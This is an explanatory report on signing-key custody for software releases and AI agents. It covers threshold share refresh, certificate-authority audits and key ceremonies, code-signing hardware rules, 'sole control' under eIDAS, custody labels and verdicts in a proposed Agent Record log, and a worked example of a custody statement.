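No single party should choose the added line. *Pivot* (2026) refreshes shares of a secret that is not used for signing. Every server contributes a random part, and the total is unpredictable as long as one server is honest. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) uses the same kind of refresh for ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature standard.

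Refreshing the shares regularly can greatly reduce the risk of theft. Suppose each of three holders has an independent 1% risk of theft each month, and a thief needs two shares. If the shares never change, the thief has about a 3.6% chance of getting two within a year. With a monthly refresh, the chance falls to about 0.4%. A single key with the same monthly risk has about an 11% chance of being stolen within a year. But if one administrator's password opens all three holders' machines, the risks aren't independent and most of the benefit disappears.

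Refreshing the shares depends on two assumptions. The first is that thieves never get enough shares from the same period. Two shares from one period reveal the secret, 5, which refreshing doesn't change, so the firm would then need a new key. The second is that the holders erase their old shares. If two holders keep backups of their March shares, a thief who gets both backups in December can recover the key. Holders must also erase the amounts they added. A thief who has holder 1's old share, 8, and finds the 4 that holder 1 added can compute the new share, 1.

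A customer can't check either assumption remotely. As with a copied key, a holder who has secretly kept an old share gives the same answers as one who has erased it. The customer also can't tell from the signatures whether the shares have been refreshed. With the new shares and the same random numbers, holders 1 and 2 compute 10 and 7, which again add up to 6 modulo 11.

A TEE can provide some evidence of erasure by attesting that its program deletes old shares, but the customer then relies on the TEE itself and on the host being unable to restore an earlier copy of the TEE's storage.

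Hardware of this kind protects less against collusion if the holders can read their own shares. Holders 1 and 3 could meet, combine their shares and recover the key without sending any message that holder 2 or a customer might see. Either of them could then sign alone. No later signature would reveal the collusion, and they would still have the key after the shares were refreshed. The customer can only judge how likely this is, which requires knowing who the holders are, whether they have staff, software or a cloud account in common, and what they would lose by cheating.

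## Auditors' reports and published custody statements

Nobody can check remotely whether a holder has erased an old key share or whether a former administrator still knows an HSM's password, but an auditor can visit, watch the staff at work and read their records. WebTrust, which dates from 2000, is one of the two main schemes for auditing certificate authorities (the organisations that issue certificates). Its methods are the closest existing model for auditing an agent's operator.

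### What an auditor sees at a key ceremony

A key ceremony is a scripted session in which staff generate an important key in front of witnesses. BDO's *Report of the Independent Accountant*, dated 30 September 2025, covers a ceremony that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer of free website certificates, ran in Utah on 3 September. The staff generated keys for two new root certificates. The auditors reviewed the script and watched every step. They also tested how the staff protected the private keys, the backup copies, and the physical keys, tokens and passwords that give access to them.

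Let's Encrypt used two standard precautions to prevent a dishonest employee from acting alone. *Multiple-person control* (called dual control when there are two people) requires more than one person for each sensitive step. *Split knowledge* gives each person only part of a secret, such as half of an access code.

The auditors could see people and equipment, but not the inside of the HSM. The conclusion that nobody made an unauthorised copy is therefore an inference from the script, the precautions and the design of the device. It is a good one, but it covers only one day, while the two certificates are valid until September 2045. TÜV's *Key Ceremony Report* (2026), on keys that the Swiss issuer SwissSign generated in May 2022, describes itself as a "point in time audit". Wilson (2024), in *MRSP 3.0*, a public discussion of Mozilla's rules for certificate authorities, calls a key generation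 report "likely useless" if the keys are unprotected afterwards.

### Covering the months after the ceremony

Mozilla can demand more of certificate authorities because it decides which ones Firefox trusts. Its *CA/Audit Statements* requires audits at least once a year, with no gaps between them, from the day an authority generates a key until Firefox no longer trusts the certificate. Mozilla's *Enhancing CA Practices* calls this "cradle-to-grave" monitoring.

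When a certificate authority asked what would happen after a gap in its audits, Wilson said Mozilla would treat the key as compromised if the gap was unjustified. If the gap was justified, Mozilla might consider an independent auditor's report on the missing period and a public explanation of how the authority had protected the key. This is strict but sensible, because a copy of the key made during the gap would still work after the audits resumed.

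The same kinds of evidence would be available for the firm's release key.

| Evidence | What the auditor observes | What the auditor infers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key ceremony | Staff following the script, and any authorised backups | Nobody made another copy | That day |
| Dual control | Two people, each using their own card or code | Nobody could use the key alone | The visit, and other days only through records |
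| Access records | Log entries for the room and the HSM | Nobody else got in | As long as the logs go back, if nobody could edit them |
| Staff changes | The dates on which leavers' cards and accounts stopped working | Leavers kept no other way in | The audit period |
| Inspection of the HSM | Its serial number, seals and settings | Nobody opened or replaced it | Since the last inspection, for the seals, but only that day for most settings |

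Auditors often check a sample of records, which is a poor way to find a single theft. The code-signing rules described below require certificate issuers to check a random 3% of the certificates they have issued. If exactly one certificate is faulty, a check of that sample has about a 3% chance of finding it. A firm that publishes a release every week can avoid this problem by having its auditor check every release.

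A favourable audit report can still list problems. GoDaddy's *WebTrust for Certification Authorities Report* covers all of 2025 and uses version 2.2.2 of the WebTrust criteria, as BDO did. The audit firm Schellman signed it on 24 February 2026. Schellman found management's assertion that the company kept effective controls "fairly stated, in all material respects". The report also lists eight problems that didn't change this opinion. In one of them, somebody tried in January 2025 to report certificates whose keys had leaked, but the company's mailbox rejected the attachment. On 21 January, four days after the date the report gives for the first notice, the company still hadn't revoked 31 of these certificates.

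Schellman warns that people can circumvent controls, that controls may fail to detect unauthorised access, and that its conclusions may not hold in the future. It didn't examine controls at the premises of GoDaddy's customers. If the firm in the example buys a certificate from GoDaddy, the firm's customers can't learn from the audit how the firm keeps its release key.

Audit reports are also slow to appear. An issuer normally has about three months after an audit period to publish the report, so the public might not read about a failure on the first day of a year-long period until 15 months later. The deadline is strict, and D-Trust, a German certificate authority, publicly reported itself for uploading its audit letters on 19 January 2026, 12 days late.

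The WebTrust seal, which an audited company can display, may be even more out of date. CPA Canada, the accountants' body that runs the scheme, says the seal is valid for a year plus a 90-day grace period unless it is suspended or revoked. If GoDaddy's seal ran from the date of Schellman's report, it could stay up until May 2027, nearly 17 months after the last day Schellman examined.

Readers of an audit report usually can't see what the auditor tested. To address this, Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) introduces Detailed Controls Reports, which must describe each control, how the auditor tested it, the result and any exceptions. The requirement applies to issuers of website certificates for audit periods starting on or after 1 July 2027. Mozilla generally expects to read the reports only when it has a reason, such as an incident. An agent's operator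 could give its customers the same information in a page or two, since it has far fewer keys and staff to describe.

### Hardware rules for code-signing keys

An industry rule already covers custody of the keys used to sign software releases. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities and software makers, sets it in *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (version 3.11.0, 16 June 2026). Since June 2023, anyone who wants a publicly trusted code-signing certificate has had to generate and keep the key in certified hardware. The issuer must obtain one of seven kinds of proof of this.

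| Accepted proof | Whose word the issuer takes |
|---|---|
| The issuer ships a device with a key that it generated inside | Its own |
| The request comes with key attestation | The device manufacturer's |
| The applicant generates the key with a prescribed combination of software and hardware | The applicant's, to the extent that the software can't check the device |
| An IT audit finds that the applicant uses only suitable hardware for such keys | The auditor's, who may work for the applicant |
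| A report shows how the applicant has configured a cloud key service | The cloud provider's, if the report comes from the provider |
| An approved auditor watches the applicant generate the key | The auditor's |
| The applicant agrees to use a signing service | The applicant's, backed by audits of the service |

The rule treats these seven proofs of custody as equal, although they clearly aren't. Key attestation is the only one whose wording requires the key to be non-exportable, while an internal audit could amount to a colleague's assurance. From September 2026 each certificate must carry an identifier showing whether the applicant went through the standard or the extended identity check, but not which proof of custody the issuer accepted.

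Certificates issued since March 2026 last at most 460 days, down from 39 months, so issuers can ask about the key more often. The firm's January key was stored as an ordinary file, so it wouldn't have qualified for a certificate. The firm could use it only because its customers' update software checked the firm's public key directly, without an issuer.

### What "sole control" means

Applicants for a code-signing certificate must promise to keep "sole control" of the key at all times, unless a signing service holds it. CPA Canada's *WebTrust Principles and Criteria for Certification Authorities* (2019) says this matters because a signer can deny having signed something if other people could have used the key. It adds that hardly anyone except certificate authorities has a good reason to back up a signing key, because a signer who loses one can make another. That advice suits a person who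 signs contracts better than a firm whose update software accepts only one key.

European law also uses the phrase "sole control" for keys that somebody else holds. Under the eIDAS Regulation of 2014, amended in 2024, an advanced electronic signature must come from a key that the signer can, with a high level of confidence, use under their sole control. In remote signing, the key is in a provider's HSM and the signer approves each signature from a phone or computer. The European standard EN 419 241-1 defines two levels of assurance for this. At the higher level, a protected module checks an approval tied to the particular document. "Sole control" here means that only the signer can cause the key to sign, even though the provider has the device and may keep backups.

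The regulation reserves signatures for people. A company uses an electronic seal instead, and for an advanced seal the regulation requires only "control", not "sole control". An operator that tells customers it has sole control of an agent's key should therefore explain what it means by that term.

Auditors of companies that own cryptocurrency have to judge control of the keys without a certificate issuer. They can ask the company to sign a message the auditor chooses, or to send a small amount to a particular address. Guidance for such audits treats a successful test as evidence that the company can use the key, but not that nobody else can. The company may even have had someone else produce the signature. If the key might be encumbered, the transfer is the better test, because a wallet program could let its user sign messages but block transfers. To judge whether the company has exclusive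 control, the auditor has to examine how it generated the key and who has had access since.

### Custody labels in the Agent Record

Most agents will never have an auditor. The Agent Record, the proposal for public logs of agents' histories, asks for much less. Every registry must record a label for each key that describes who or what holds it. The 1F916 Protocol Project lists seven labels and allows more:

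- self-held, platform-held and household-held;
- threshold, with the number of shares and how many it takes to sign;
- a cloud key service or an HSM;
- session-delegated.

Software that checks a signature must display the label beside the result. This is a good rule because a customer who sees "valid signature, platform-held key" can tell that the hosting company could have signed, while one who sees only "valid signature" may overlook that possibility. But the draft doesn't define the labels, so "self-held" could mean two very different things: that only the agent's own program can reach the key, or that the operator keeps it in a file.

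The checking software must also give one of four verdicts on an agent's exported record.

| Verdict | What the software found |
|---|---|
| Witnessed | Every proof is valid, and a witness the customer already knew has confirmed that the log continues from an earlier state |
| Consistent but unwitnessed | Every proof is valid under a registry key that the customer supplied, but no such witness has confirmed it |
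| Unanchored | Every proof is valid, but all the keys came with the record itself |
| Diverged | A proof failed, a key didn't match, or a witness refused to confirm the log |

The third verdict exists because a forger can invent a history, sign it with fresh keys and send those keys along with it. It is easy to accept such keys by mistake. Two outside reviewers examined the project's own software within a day, and each found a case in which the software accepted a key from the record it was checking.

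None of the verdicts covers how the key is held. The firm could keep its key in a file, register it as "HSM" and still get the best verdict, because the log would preserve the false label without altering it.

According to the draft, an attacker's signatures look the same as the agent's between the theft of the key and its revocation, and this period "cannot be closed, only bounded". A log that publishes its state every five minutes, as the project's registry does, shows precisely when the key was revoked but not when it was stolen.

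So far this is one project's proposal. The IETF's page for the 1F916 Protocol Project lists the current version, dated 12 August 2026, as an individual draft that expires on 13 February 2027, and names its author only as "1F916 Maintainer". One registry uses the design, for a community of just over 600 agents. The project requires two independent verifiers before it will consider version 0.1 finished, but when the draft came out, nobody outside the project had built one from it.

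### Who can check a label, and what a false one costs

Some custody labels are believable because they make the operator look worse. For example, an operator has little reason to claim falsely that its hosting company holds the key. The label "HSM" (hardware security module) makes the operator look better, so it needs evidence, some of which the device can provide. A cloud provider can confirm that a key is in its service. The holders of a threshold key can each confirm that they have a share, but they can't confirm that nobody ever had the whole key. If the label is "self-held", meaning that the operator keeps the key itself, nobody outside the operator can check it.

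The Agent Record sets no penalty for a false label. It does preserve the label with a reliable date, so an operator can't later deny having made the claim. Whether that deters anyone depends on what the operator could lose. If a lie saves an amount $S$, somebody discovers it with probability $p$, and discovery costs the operator $L$, then lying pays whenever

$$S > pL$$

Suppose proper hardware and procedures would cost the firm $20,000 a year, and the chance of a false custody claim being discovered is 5%. Honesty would be cheaper only if the firm expected to lose more than $400,000 upon discovery. A well-known company might lose that much through damage to its reputation, but the operator of an agent newly registered under a new name would not.

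A contract can raise the cost of a false statement. Code-signing applicants promise sole control of their keys for the benefit of both the certificate issuer and the people who rely on the certificate, and the issuer must ensure the agreement is legally enforceable. The issuer is also liable, and for certificates with the extended identity check, it can't cap its liability for proven claims below $2,000 per customer or relying party for each certificate. It must also carry at least $5 million of professional liability insurance, unless it has the finances to insure itself. If the firm in the example accepted the same $2,000 minimum liability to its own customers, 200 successful claims would reach the example's $400,000.

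A promise about custody is hard to enforce because the customer has to prove that the firm broke it. If a thief copies the key unnoticed, neither side may know how it happened. It is better for the firm to promise to pay for harm from any bad release signed with its key before it announces a revocation. To make a claim, the customer then needs only the file, the signature, and evidence of the date and the harm. This promise gives the firm a reason to protect the key even in ways nobody can observe, and to announce a theft quickly, because the announcement ends its liability for new signatures. An insurer that covers the promise would probably want to inspect the firm's custody arrangements itself.

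Such a promise is worth only as much as the firm can pay. An anonymous operator's promise is worth nothing, and $2,000 would cover little of a hospital's losses from infected servers.

### A custody statement for the release agent

Suppose that on 1 September the firm generates a replacement key in an HSM on its own premises while an outside auditor watches. The agent stays in the cloud and requests signatures over the network. The auditor returns on 1 October, and the firm publishes a one-page statement the same day.

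| Statement | Basis | Date or period |
|---|---|---|
| This statement covers the release key in the attached HSM record | Device-attested | 1 October |
| The HSM generated the key and has never allowed its export | Device-attested | 1 September to 1 October |
| The HSM runs firmware 2.1.0 | Device-attested | 1 October only |
| Two engineers generated the key from a script and made no backup | Auditor-observed | 1 September |
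| The key that will replace this one is in a safe at another site | Auditor-observed | 1 September |
| Only the build server's account can request signatures | Auditor-observed | 1 October only |
| The same was true throughout September | Merely declared | September |
| The public log contains five releases, and a named engineer approved each one | Auditor-observed, from the log and all five approval records | September |
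| An engineer left, and we closed her account the same day | Auditor-observed, from account records | 12 September |
| She has no other means of access | Merely declared | Since 12 September |
| Nobody outside the firm can demand or block a signature | Merely declared | September |
| We know of no misuse of this key | Merely declared | September |
| We kept the January key in a file, and somebody copied it on 10 August. Do not rely on its signatures unless we have signed the same release again | Merely declared | January to August |
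| We will pay for harm from any bad release signed with the new key before we announce its revocation, up to $50,000 per customer | Merely declared, but binding under our contract | From 1 September |
| We will publish the next statement by 1 November | Merely declared | |

The firm should sign the page with its long-term key and attach the HSM's record and the auditor's signed letter. Without these attachments, a customer would have only the firm's word that a device or an auditor had confirmed anything on the page.

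The line about the build server's account in September probably gives customers the least assurance. Somebody could have added a second account on the 10th, had a release signed and then removed the account. The auditor compared every logged release with its approval, so that release would have stood out, as long as customers' software rejects releases missing from the log.

If the firm had published such a page about the January key on 15 August, the line "We have the only copy" would have been labelled "merely declared", like nearly every other line. Customers still wouldn't have known about the theft five days earlier, but they could have seen that nobody had checked for one.
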